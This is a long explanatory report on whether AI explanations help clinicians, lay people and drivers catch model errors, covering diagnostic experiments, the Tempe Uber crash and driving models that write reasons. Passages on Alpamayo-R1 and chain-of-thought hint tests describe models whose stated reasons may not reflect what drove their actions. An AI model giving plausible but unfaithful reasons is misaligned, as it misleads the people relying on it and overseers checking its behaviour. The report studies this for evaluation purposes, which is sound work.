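An explanation is derived from the case and the model's answer, so an ideal decision-maker who already knows how the model and the data behave would learn nothing new from it. For real people, explanations can make that information easier to use. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) estimates that, compared with seeing only the AI's prediction, making full use of the text could improve accuracy by roughly 10 percent in detecting deceptive text and 15 percent in judging sentiment. In the deception study, all three types of explanation improved people's decisions,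 but by much less than the estimate.

People may also need practice at catching a model's errors. A meta-analysis found that people working with AI did no better, on average, than the better of the two alone. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that this result is too pessimistic because it takes too little account of how people learn. The participants who judged book reviews saw the right answer after every attempt, so they may have learned when to doubt the model. Many real decisions provide less feedback. For example, a bank that rejects a loan application never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid.

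## What explanations do for doctors making a diagnosis

Doctors know more about disease than people recruited online do, so they might be better at spotting a bad reason. Three randomised experiments have tested this by giving clinicians advice that was sometimes wrong.

### Heat maps that showed the fault

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) deliberately biased some of their models. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read real cases of acute respiratory failure, with symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause. They assessed two cases alone and six with a model's predictions, three from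 a standard model and three from a biased one. About half the clinicians also saw heat maps.

The researchers chose faults that a heat map could reveal. They presented one model as a pneumonia model, though it had learned to predict age, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. It gave patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia, and its maps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. Another model tended to diagnose overweight people with heart failure. Its maps highlighted body fat, one of the researchers told Axios for *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023).

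| Clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change from working alone (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 73.0% | |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 points (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard model with heat maps | 77.4% | +4.4 points (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 points (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with heat maps | 63.9% | −9.1 points (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased models, the heat maps recovered 2.3 of the 11.3 points of accuracy that clinicians lost. The confidence interval for that recovery runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the maps may have slightly reduced accuracy or recovered more than half of the loss. They also raised accuracy by about 1.5 points with the standard model. If clinicians had used the maps as a warning of bias, the maps should have helped far more with the biased models.

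This directly tests the premise that a reader can judge a model's reasons and will act on that judgement. The models had a serious fault, the maps showed it, and the clinicians could see the whole case. Most of them may not have known what to look for. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that two thirds were unaware that AI could be systematically biased against or towards groups of patients. According to Healthcare Dive, the researchers also suggested that clinicians might need more training with the explanations, or that images are a poor way to show what a model is doing. Heat maps are often coarse, so a clinician who saw colour on the ribs could reasonably have taken it for imprecision.

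### Written reasons and the public

Explanations written in sentences are easier to understand than heat maps. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two, along with two other forms of advice. The study appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training looked at photographs of skin and decided whether each showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. Everyone saw 12 photographs, selected so that the model was right about 10 and wrong about 2. One group got only the model's answer and its confidence. The others also got a Grad-CAM heat map, three similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or a short list of reasons written by GPT-4V, a language model from OpenAI that accepts images.

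A separate model made the diagnosis. The researchers gave GPT-4V that model's answer, right or wrong, and prompted it to justify the answer from the photograph, listing only criteria it was certain of. The resulting explanation could be plausible, but nothing in the procedure ensured that it reflected what the diagnostic model had used to reach its answer.

| Participants saw | Change when the model was right | Change when the model was wrong | Overall change |
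|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points | +5.5 points |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 points | −17.0 points | +6.3 points |
| Written reasons | +13.4 points | −21.1 points | +7.7 points |

Written reasons helped people most when the model was right and hurt them most when it was wrong, which suggests that they made people more willing to follow the model but no better at judging it. People did not discount poor explanations either. Three dermatologists rated the quality of every explanation. When the model was right, low-quality text helped people about 9 points more than low-quality similar photographs and about 12 points more than low-quality heat maps.

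GPT-4V rarely invented a clinical sign and more often cited a real but ambiguous one. In one case, it mistook an irregular, benign mole for a melanoma, and its explanation included "The shape of one half does not match the other half". Asymmetry is a standard warning sign of melanoma, but some harmless moles are also asymmetrical, and a person without training can't know how much weight to give it. When the model was wrong, written reasons also weakened the link between people's confidence and their accuracy.

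### When written reasons stop paying

A hospital or an app maker has to weigh the extra gain from written reasons against the extra harm. At 10 right answers in 12, the average changes in accuracy are:

written reasons: (10 × 13.4 − 2 × 21.1) / 12 = 7.65 points

answer and confidence only: (10 × 8.6 − 2 × 14.6) / 12 = 4.73 points

Written reasons come out about 2.9 points ahead, in line with the overall changes that Xu and colleagues measured. They add 13.4 − 8.6 = 4.8 points when the model is right and cost 21.1 − 14.6 = 6.5 points when it is wrong. If the model's accuracy is a, the two balance when

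4.8 × a = 6.5 × (1 − a), so a = 6.5 / 11.3 = 0.575

If the model is right less than 57.5 percent of the time, people would do better with its answer alone than with written reasons added, but better still without the model. By the same arithmetic, the model lowers people's accuracy if it is right less than 62.9 percent of the time when it gives only an answer, or less than 61.2 percent when it also gives written reasons. On these figures, any model accurate enough to help the public with this task would help more, on average, if it gave written reasons.

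This calculation assumes that the effects stay constant as the model's accuracy changes, but they may not. People might grow suspicious of a model that is often wrong, which would reduce the harm from each error. They might also stop checking a model that is nearly always right, and then each error would do more harm. The figures are also imprecise. Neither the extra gain nor the extra harm from written reasons was statistically significant alone; only the combined pattern was. The overall advantage of 2.9 points could also be due to chance (p = 0.10).

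The calculation also counts every mistake equally. Across all four kinds of advice, the model raised accuracy by 11.1 points on harmless moles but only 0.5 points on melanomas, so people gained mainly by raising fewer false alarms. Someone who dismisses a melanoma loses much more than someone who has a harmless mole examined. If 100 people each judge the 12 photographs and the model is right on 10 of them, written reasons prevent 10 × 4.8 = 48 mistakes and cause 2 × 6.5 = 13. If the mistakes they cause are, on average, more than 3.7 times as serious as those they prevent, the answer alone is better.

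### Skill or a low starting point

In the second experiment, Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians a much harder task. They had up to three guesses to name the disease in a photograph, rather than a choice between two answers. Most of the photographs showed one of four diseases, including Lyme disease and eczema, and the rest showed other common conditions. The researchers again selected the images, so that the model was right about 79 percent of the time. In ordinary testing, its balanced accuracy on the four main diseases (the average of its accuracy on each) was only 48 percent.

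Without help, the physicians' first guess was right 11.5 percent of the time. The model's advice raised this by 21.5 points, to about 33 percent. When the model was wrong, their accuracy hardly changed, whichever kind of explanation they saw. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu told Zewe that a clinician "already has a diagnosis in mind" and checks the AI against it, and so catches a bad explanation.

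The physicians' low starting accuracy makes that hard to establish. Only 11.5% of their initial diagnoses were correct. If their starting accuracy was the same on the images that the model got wrong, it could not have fallen by more than 11.5 points, even if they had copied the model every time. The public lost between 14.6 and 21.1 points, more than the physicians could have lost. With about 2.5 such images each, the 153 physicians would have started with roughly 44 correct answers between them. Keeping those answers is a sign of skill, but 44 is a small number to judge by. The rest of their initial answers on these images were wrong, so switching to the model's wrong diagnosis would not have lowered their accuracy.

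The physicians also left a lot of good advice unused. Their first guess was right 33 percent of the time, but it would have been right about 79 percent of the time if they had always copied the model's answer. The right diagnosis was among their three guesses about 60 percent of the time, so many of them apparently listed the model's suggestion below their own. This underreliance would protect a doctor from wrong advice even if the doctor could not tell it from right advice.

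To separate skill from task difficulty, the researchers gave the same photographs to 320 medical students. They called participants deferential if they answered correctly only when the model was right. The share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians. That supports the skill explanation, but the measure is unreliable at such low accuracy. A physician who ignored the model and got 11.5 percent of images right would still miss both of two images about 78 percent of the time (0.885²), and so could count as deferential. People who know less about skin disease will look more deferential on this measure, whether or not they follow the model.

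*The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (Ankolekar, 2026) cites a mammography study in which wrong AI suggestions pulled radiologists towards the wrong diagnosis, regardless of their experience. This is further evidence against experts being generally resistant to wrong suggestions. The radiologists were working in their own specialty, on a task where they had more accuracy to lose.

### How well confidence matched accuracy

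Written reasons raised the physicians' accuracy the least, by 17.7 points compared with 25.8 for the model's answer and confidence alone, although the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.27). They may also have helped physicians match their confidence to their accuracy. The correlation between the two was almost zero (0.08) among physicians working without AI and 0.49 among those who saw written reasons. The benefit remained on images that the model got wrong, where the other kinds of advice made the match worse.

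This could be useful because a doctor who knows that a diagnosis is doubtful can order a biopsy or refer the patient to a dermatologist. But the reported p-value implies that the figure of 0.49 comes from only about 26 data points, probably one per physician. If so, it shows that more confident physicians were more accurate, but not that each physician could tell which of their own diagnoses were doubtful, which is what a referral depends on.

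Explanations can make doctors more confident without making them more accurate. Chanda and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, built a system that names the features of a melanoma and marks where they are. Dermatologists were more confident and trusted the system more with these explanations than with a conventional AI, but Xu and colleagues cite the study as finding no significant difference in diagnostic accuracy between the two. When doctor and system agreed on the diagnosis, trust was only weakly correlated (0.087) with how much their reasons overlapped. However, an eye-tracking study with a similar system, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), reports that accuracy improved.

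### Whether the doctor or the model answers first

Asking people to commit to an answer before they see the model's can reduce overreliance in everyday tasks. Xu and colleagues tested both orders with the public and the physicians. In half of the arrangements, participants gave a diagnosis, then saw the model's advice and could revise their answer. In the others, they saw the advice with the photograph, then reconsidered their diagnosis after the advice was hidden.

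Seeing the model's answer first made no significant difference to final accuracy. Accuracy under the two orders differed by half a percentage point for the public and 2 points for the physicians. Seeing the answer first did increase the share of deferential participants. Among the public, the average increase was 8.4 percentage points, which was not significant after adjustment for age, experience and other differences. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, in those who saw written reasons.

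Xu and colleagues call this clear evidence that clinicians should answer first. That seems too strong, since final accuracy was about the same and the measure of deference works poorly for the physicians. Radiology researchers, whose own experiment is described below, also cite contrary evidence from diagnostic software. Its suggestions improved accuracy significantly if they came before doctors had formed a first hypothesis, but had little effect afterwards. Both results could be true, because early advice may bring up a disease the doctor would never have considered, and may also fix the doctor's attention on the wrong one. A hospital would then have to decide whether its doctors more often overlook the right disease or fixate on a wrong one.

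### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

The most encouraging result for written reasons comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 published cases, each with a short description and one or two CT or MRI images. The radiologists typed in a diagnosis, with no list of options to choose from. One group worked without AI, and the other three received advice that GPT-4 had written in different formats:

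- a single diagnosis with little or no reasoning, about 63 words long
- five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, each with a short justification
- a single diagnosis with a chain of thought, about 189 words long

The team kept all of GPT-4's mistakes. Because the instructions affected its answers as well as its explanations, the three groups did not get equally good advice. The ranges in the table show how the rate varied depending on whether the explanation itself was correct.

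| Advice | Model right | Gain over no AI | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | +5.0 points | 81.2–90.1% | 25.0–30.6% |
| Five diagnoses (first choice) | 65% | +2.5 points | 75.0–87.7% | 63.3–80.0% |
| Diagnosis with chain of thought | 80% | +12.2 points | 90.8–94.0% | 30.4% |

Only the 12.2-point gain was statistically significant. The group that saw the chain of thought also did 7.2 points better than the group that saw a single diagnosis (confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the model's errors.

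The study's own figures don't support the claim that seeing a chain of thought, rather than a single diagnosis, made radiologists better at rejecting wrong advice. Radiologists who saw the chain of thought followed wrong advice 30.4 percent of the time. Those who saw little or no reasoning followed it 25.0 percent of the time when the brief explanation was correct and 30.6 percent when it was not. The first group had 23 radiologists and 4 wrong diagnoses, and the second had 24 radiologists and 5 wrong diagnoses, so the overall rates were about 30 percent (28 of 92 decisions) and 28 percent (34 of 120).

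The gain seems to have come from better advice, which radiologists also accepted more readily. GPT-4 was right on one more case out of 20 when it reasoned step by step. If radiologists accept correct advice about nine times in ten, that case could account for up to 4.5 of the 7.2 points, or less if some of them would have got it right anyway. The rest could come from their greater willingness to follow correct advice. The chain-of-thought group was still ahead after the team adjusted statistically for the quality of the advice. The team also looked only at cases where the model was equally right or wrong in every format. There, the chain-of-thought group scored 94.0 percent and the single-diagnosis group 89.6 percent, but the chain of thought had no significant effect. This comparison leaves out some of the cases where advice mattered most, so it doesn't rule out a benefit.

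Errors in the reasoning made little difference to what the radiologists did. They accepted right diagnoses 94.0 percent of the time when the chain of thought contained a mistake and 90.8 percent when it didn't. Every wrong diagnosis came with faulty reasoning, but so did some right ones, so a mistake in the reasoning wasn't a reliable sign of a wrong answer. It is unclear whether chains of thought give a model's real reasons, but a radiologist can check a statement about a scan either way.

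Lists of five diagnoses did worst. In three of the seven cases where GPT-4's first choice was wrong, its second choice was right, yet radiologists followed the wrong first choice between 63 and 80 percent of the time. Doctors normally draw up such lists to avoid settling on one disease too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so readers stop considering diseases that aren't on it.

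GPT-4 alone did better than every group of radiologists, including those who had its advice, so no group achieved complementary performance. As with the hotel reviews, accepting more advice would have raised the radiologists' scores, but with a weaker model it could lower them. The team ran the experiment in late 2025 with a version of GPT-4 from early 2024, so newer models may have a larger lead over radiologists.

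### Explanations that mark a place to look

Heat maps have helped radiologists on a task where they could check what the maps showed. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) asked radiologists whether each of 50 chest X-rays showed at least one lung lesion. Those who saw only the AI's output had a balanced accuracy of 79.1 percent, the average of the share of diseased images they caught and the share of healthy images they cleared. Those who also saw a heat map reached 83.8 percent, an improvement of 4.7 points (confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3).

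Both groups detected disease in 90.4 percent of the images that showed it, so the improvement came from fewer false alarms. Judging from the averages, the share of healthy images correctly cleared rose from about 68 to 77 percent. This makes sense if the radiologists looked at the marked area and saw no lesion there. The clinicians who saw bones highlighted in Jabbour's study could not check the explanation this way. They were trying to find the cause of a patient's respiratory failure, and they could not determine whether it was pneumonia by looking harder at the ribs.

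Other studies have found smaller benefits or none. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5 percent accurate on their own, 87.7 percent with the AI's prediction and 88.5 percent when they also saw a saliency map. The last increase was not statistically significant. Since the surgeons went through the three conditions in the same order, some of the gain could have come from practice.

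The kind of explanation affects which errors a radiologist can find. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* interviewed radiologists who had used three types of explanation to judge how far a cancer had spread. One type let them verify individual lesions and catch localized mistakes, but not evaluate the system's overall classification of the cancer. They most trusted another type that followed clinical reasoning more closely, but it took more mental effort to use. A hospital that wants doctors to catch errors in both lesions and stages may need more than one type, which would give doctors more to read.

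Some favourable results don't show whether explanations help people catch errors. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* gave participants only correct advice, so an explanation that just made people more likely to follow advice would also have improved their accuracy.

### What cases on a screen leave out

In all three main experiments, clinicians diagnosed patients they would never meet. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their physicians had only a photograph, with no age, history or physical examination. A primary care physician who can ask about a tick bite would probably recognise Lyme disease more than 11.5 percent of the time, and would have more reason to reject a wrong suggestion. Jabbour's clinicians did have histories and test results, but they could not order another test or see whether treatment worked.

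A clinician in an experiment can also take time over a case that would get a few seconds on a busy ward. AuntMinnie reports that the editorial accompanying Jabbour's study predicted that time pressure would worsen errors from automation bias. But doctors may be more careful when a patient could die. Experiments can't measure either effect if wrong answers have no consequences.

The errors were also unusually common. Half of the predictions in Jabbour's study came from a biased model. Xu's models were wrong on roughly one case in five or six, and GPT-4 was wrong on 20 to 35 percent of Spitzer's cases, depending on the format. If a hospital's model were wrong on one case in 50, a doctor who used it for 20 cases a day would meet about two errors in a five-day week. That gives little practice in recognising errors, and long runs of good advice may lead the doctor to stop reading the explanations.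 Or a doctor who uses one model for a year may learn where it fails. Experiments with 12 or 20 cases can't show which is more likely, which is why Spitzer and colleagues call for longer studies.

A better diagnosis doesn't always help the patient. A doctor who wrongly accepts "pneumonia" may give antibiotics that do little harm, or may miss heart failure that needs urgent treatment. Each counts as one error in an accuracy table. Spitzer and colleagues note that they did not assess the harm from wrong decisions or any other patient outcome.

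Few researchers test explanations on doctors. *Clinicians' Voice* (Röber, Goedhart and Birbil, 2024) cites a review of 512 articles on explainable AI in which almost 60 percent included no evaluation and only 8 percent included a qualitative evaluation by experts in the field. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support*, a more recent review of 20 studies, found none that examined whether explanations had influenced clinical decisions. To find out how explanations affect patients, a hospital would have to give all its doctors the same model, randomly choose which of them see its reasons, and count missed diseases, unnecessary treatments and deaths. The MASAI trial tracked patient outcomes, but it compared screening with and without AI, not AI with and without explanations.

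## Explanations in self-driving vehicles

Nobody can check a self-driving car's reasons before each action. At 45 miles an hour, the car covers 20 metres every second, and its software may revise its plan ten times in that second, which is too fast for a person to read a reason for each plan. A radiologist, by contrast, can take a minute over a scan before accepting a model's diagnosis.

Explanations can still be useful at other times. Before deployment, engineers can study why a vehicle behaves as it does in tests. During a drive, a message can prepare a driver who may have to take over, or inform a passenger who can't take over. After a crash, investigators need to know what went wrong. In the talk *Explainability and Standards for Connected, Cooperative, Automated Mobility (CCAM)*, Balcombe (2023) distinguishes between authorising a vehicle's intended behaviour, with evidence from testing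 and simulation, and monitoring its actual behaviour on the road. Balcombe also describes an imagined crash in which a vehicle hits a girl called Molly while she is crossing a road alone. If nobody else was there, only the vehicle's records can show whether and when it detected her.

### The Tempe crash, second by second

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving, with an operator at the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the software's calculations from the vehicle's records and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Most of the software's classifications of Herzberg came from lidar, a sensor that measures distance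 with laser pulses.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | Not in the car's path | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the car's path | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, not in the car's path | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and moving along the next lane | None |
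| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, not in the car's path | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path | Plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Detects an emergency, but waits |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Sounds a warning and starts to slow |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but the software failed to predict her path. Each time the software reclassified her, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict where she would go. It therefore treated a person walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, each predicted to stay still or follow a lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

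The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but did not brake, because Uber had programmed a one-second delay. Engineers were worried about false alarms, and the delay gave the software time to confirm the danger and the operator time to react. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise it would warn the operator and slow down gradually. Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car.

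A rough calculation shows the effect of these choices. A car braking at 7 metres per second squared needs about 28 metres to stop from 44 miles an hour. When the software first classified Herzberg as a bicycle, she was about 50 metres away. At 1.2 seconds before impact, she was about 22 metres away, too close for the car to stop, but immediate full braking could in theory have cut the speed at impact from 39 miles an hour to less than 20.

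This explanation is more faithful than most heat maps because the records contain the values the software used to plan its path. Engineers could also act on it. Uber removed the delay, made the software keep an object's history when its classification changed, and ran the new version on the sensor data from the crash. According to Uber, the new version identified a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before impact.

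But investigators couldn't explain the whole crash from the software's records. The NTSB said the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by a phone, and it criticised Uber's safety management and Arizona's oversight. Investigators learned about the operator from a camera inside the car and from phone records. An explanation on the dashboard wouldn't have helped, because the operator was looking elsewhere.

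Reconstruction also depends on the company disclosing what it knows. In October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had knocked into its path. The taxi's software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the taxi pulled over, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet. Engineers could establish this from the records, but Cruise later admitted sending federal regulators a false report that left out the dragging.

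### The same crash with a single network

Uber's software had separate stages for detecting objects, predicting their paths and planning a response, so it produced intermediate results that investigators could read. An end-to-end model replaces these stages with one neural network. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016), by Bojarski and colleagues at the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes a network that turned images from a front camera directly into steering commands. If a network like that had been driving in Tempe, its records would have consisted of images and steering angles, without labels such as "bicycle", so investigators could not have seen the classification changing.

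Investigators could still run the recorded images through the same network and confirm that it gave the same commands. They could then edit the images by removing the bicycle, brightening the street or moving the pedestrian to a crosswalk, and see which changes made the car respond in time. DeGrave's team did the same when it moved markers between X-rays. These tests could show that the network fails to respond to people with bicycles at night, which would be enough to justify taking the cars off the road. They probably wouldn't show why, and an edited image may be so unusual that this alone changes the output.

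Investigators could have made some of the Tempe findings just as easily if the car had used an end-to-end network. Engineers wrote the one-second delay and the rule about hard braking as ordinary instructions, and a company could put the same instructions around such a network. But investigators would not have had the account of how the software perceived Herzberg and predicted her movements.

### Driving models that write their reasons

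Developers have tried to fill this gap by training networks to state a reason along with each action. *An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model* (Hosseini Azad, Baradaran Shokouhi and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that takes a dashboard-camera image and chooses from four actions, such as "stop" or "turn left", and 21 reasons, such as a green light or a pedestrian in the way. The network calculates the probability of each action first and passes the results to the part that selects reasons. The team considers this an improvement on earlier networks, whose explanations didn't take into account the decision they were explaining. But this order also means that the stated reason can't have influenced the action.

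Hosseini Azad and colleagues measure success with a score called Joint F1, which gives credit only if the action and the reason are both correct. They treat 33 action-reason pairs as valid. The score compares the network's answers with labels in the dataset, not with what the network used to choose the action. Suppose a car ahead brakes for a pedestrian. A network that responds only to the brake lights but reports "pedestrian" would still get full credit.

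NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 (2025) writes its reasons before it chooses a path. It works in three steps:

1. A vision-language model receives camera images and the car's recent movements.
2. It writes a short text that names a driving decision and its causes, such as slowing down because a cyclist is moving into the lane.
3. A second component, which has access to the model's internal activity, generates a path for the next few seconds.

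The developers trained the model on driving clips paired with explanations that people and other models had written together. Each explanation had to link a decision to something that could have caused it, so general remarks about the weather or driving carefully didn't count. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for driving well, for reasoning that another AI model rated highly, and for doing what it had said it would do.

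To measure the match between words and actions, a program converts the planned path into simple manoeuvres, such as braking or steering left. It then works out from the text which manoeuvres the model intended:

consistency = 1 if the text and the path agree on both speed and direction, otherwise 0

NVIDIA reports that reinforcement learning improved this consistency by 37 percent and the rated quality of the reasoning by 45 percent. On difficult cases, the model planned paths up to 12 percent more accurately than a version that wrote no reasons.

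The consistency score would detect a model that writes "stop for the cyclist" and keeps going, a serious fault that is easy to miss among millions of plans. It can't show whether the cyclist was the reason for stopping. A model that stopped because of brake lights but wrote about a cyclist would score 1, and could do the same under Joint F1. Rewarding agreement could even train a model to write text that matches a path it would have taken anyway. The 12 percent improvement is some evidence that reasoning helps, but training on the texts may have improved the whole network without making each path depend on the reasoning written before it.

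A stronger test would be to change the text and check whether the path changes, or to remove the cyclist from the images and check whether the car still slows. The hint tests on language models showed that a chain of thought can read well and still leave out what decided the answer.

Alpamayo-R1 takes 99 milliseconds to produce its reasoning and a path, during which a car at 45 miles an hour travels about 2 metres. A person would need a second or more to read the reasoning, so the text is most useful to engineers, who could search thousands of hours of driving for every stop where the stated reason was a pedestrian and then check whether one was there. It would also give crash investigators a lead, though they would have to confirm it by replaying the images.

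### What drivers and passengers gain from being told

In some automated cars, a person still has to watch the road or be ready to take over. In *Why did my car just do that?*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2015) tested what such a car should tell its driver. They put 64 people in a driving simulator with automatic braking and varied the spoken message that came just before the car acted. Some drivers heard how the car was acting ("The car is braking"), some heard why ("Obstacle ahead"), some heard both, and some heard nothing.

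Drivers who heard only "how" messages drove poorly. Those who heard only "why" messages drove better and liked the messages best. Drivers who heard both drove most safely but felt more negative about the experience. One likely explanation is that "how" messages describe braking the driver can already feel, while a "why" message such as "Obstacle ahead" directs attention to the road. The "why" message helped because the driver could look up and respond to the obstacle without understanding the software. The experiment didn't test what drivers do when the car gives a wrong reason.

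Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *To Explain or Not to Explain*, asked when people want an explanation. Participants watched driving videos and rated how necessary an explanation was, and the team published ratings for 1,103 clips. People tended to agree that near-crashes needed explaining, but disagreed about ordinary driving and about unusual situations that weren't dangerous. Their ratings also depended on what kind of driver they were. But a near-crash leaves the least time for a message, so the explanation will usually have to come afterwards. Even "Obstacle ahead" takes about a second to say, and in Tempe the software recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

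A passenger in a driverless car has nothing to take over, so the question becomes whether a message is worth the interruption. Hamid, Li and Liang (2026), in *When2Talk*, had 41 people ride through a virtual city as passengers, sometimes watching the road and sometimes using a phone. On one set of rides, the car announced every event immediately. On the other, it followed a plan that the researchers had fixed in advance, and spoke at once, spoke 20 seconds later or said nothing. Passengers rated each event from 1 to 7. These are four of the six events, with the rating for the car that always spoke followed by the rating for the selective one:

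| Event | Passenger's activity | Selective car | Interruption | Usefulness | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | Watching the road | Silent | 3.68 / 1.49 | 4.71 / 2.39 | 5.29 / 4.63 |
| Emergency vehicle | Using phone on and off | Spoke at once | 1.90 / 2.46 | 5.88 / 5.93 | 5.88 / 5.56 |
| Blocked drop-off point | Watching a video | Spoke later | 4.34 / 2.51 | 5.10 / 4.78 | 4.73 / 5.00 |
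| Mild slowdown | Watching a video | Silent | 4.39 / 2.20 | 3.56 / 2.44 | 4.29 / 4.98 |

Across all six events, selective speech reduced the interruption rating from 3.71 to 2.14 but also reduced the usefulness rating from 4.51 to 3.71. The loss of usefulness came from the events where the car stayed silent. Delaying a message made it less disruptive without making it significantly less useful. Small differences in these ratings don't mean much, because passengers gave the selective car a higher interruption rating in the emergency vehicle event even though both cars gave the same message at the same moment.

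Average trust was almost identical, at 4.95 and 4.96, but passengers who already trusted automated vehicles tended to rate the selective car higher, while those who didn't tended to prefer the one that always spoke. One passenger wanted to hear about the emergency vehicle because the message "confirms that the car noticed the event too". Others didn't see the need for messages about things they could see through the windscreen. All the participants were between 19 and 30, and most had never been in an automated vehicle, so older or more experienced passengers might want something different.

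A message can confirm that the car noticed something only if it is based on what the car detected. In the experiment, the researchers had recorded every message and scripted every event beforehand, so passengers never heard a false message. In a real system, the messages could easily fail to match what the car detected. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (Braoui, Bouali and Farhi, 2026) describes a simulated car that passengers can ask to drive fast, drive comfortably or stop. One neural network controls the speed. If safety prevents the car from doing what the passenger asked, a separate language model explains why, using the request, the traffic situation and the car's action.

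Explaining only these conflicts sensibly avoids constant talk. But the language model has no information about how the driving network reached its decision. Braoui and colleagues found that the network learned to stop more reliably if they placed an imaginary car at the stop line whenever a light turned red or a pedestrian appeared. A passenger may therefore hear that the car is stopping for a pedestrian when the network is braking as it would behind another car. Most passengers would accept that explanation as true, since the imaginary car is there because of the pedestrian. But an engineer who wanted to know why the car had stopped in the wrong place would need to know that the network was responding to the imaginary car.

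### What manufacturers have to show before deployment

Engineers have time to examine a model properly, and some industry standards encourage them to. *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, 2026) examines four safety standards and guides for vehicles and machine learning to find where they require explanatory evidence. One of them, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), treats explainability as a property relevant to safety. Its techniques include counterfactual analysis, which examines what would have happened if something had been different. But the standards, as Priyadershi notes, describe results without prescribing methods, so someone still has to decide whether a heat map counts as evidence of a cause.

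The first global rules for driverless systems take a broader approach. A United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted two versions of them on 24 June 2026. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), written before the vote, the UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, such as EU members and Japan. The Global Technical Regulation is a template that countries such as the United States and China can adopt through their own laws. Both cover cars that do all the driving in certain conditions, including cars that may ask a person to take over.

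A formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives governments six months to object to the binding version of the new global rules for driverless vehicles. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will count as adopted and take effect at the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the rules would enter into force in about a month, which was wrong for the binding version.

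The rules have four main requirements. A manufacturer must have an audited safety management system, an organised way of finding and controlling risks throughout the product's life. It must also present a safety case, install equipment that records safety-relevant data, and monitor and report how its vehicles perform on the road. According to the session reports in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, the rules rely more on management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

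A safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. A manufacturer might claim that its car avoids pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk at night. The argument could be that the car detects them from beyond its stopping distance in all conditions where it is allowed to drive. The evidence would be simulated crossings, track tests with dummies and measurements of detection distance. Anyone who had tried to support this claim for Uber's software would have found that it made no allowance for such pedestrians.

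Some requirements are easy to test this way, but regulations set no exact measure for others. One example is the central requirement of the UN rules, that the system be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes how a manufacturer in such cases has to argue its case with numerical evidence and show how the system responds in relevant scenarios.

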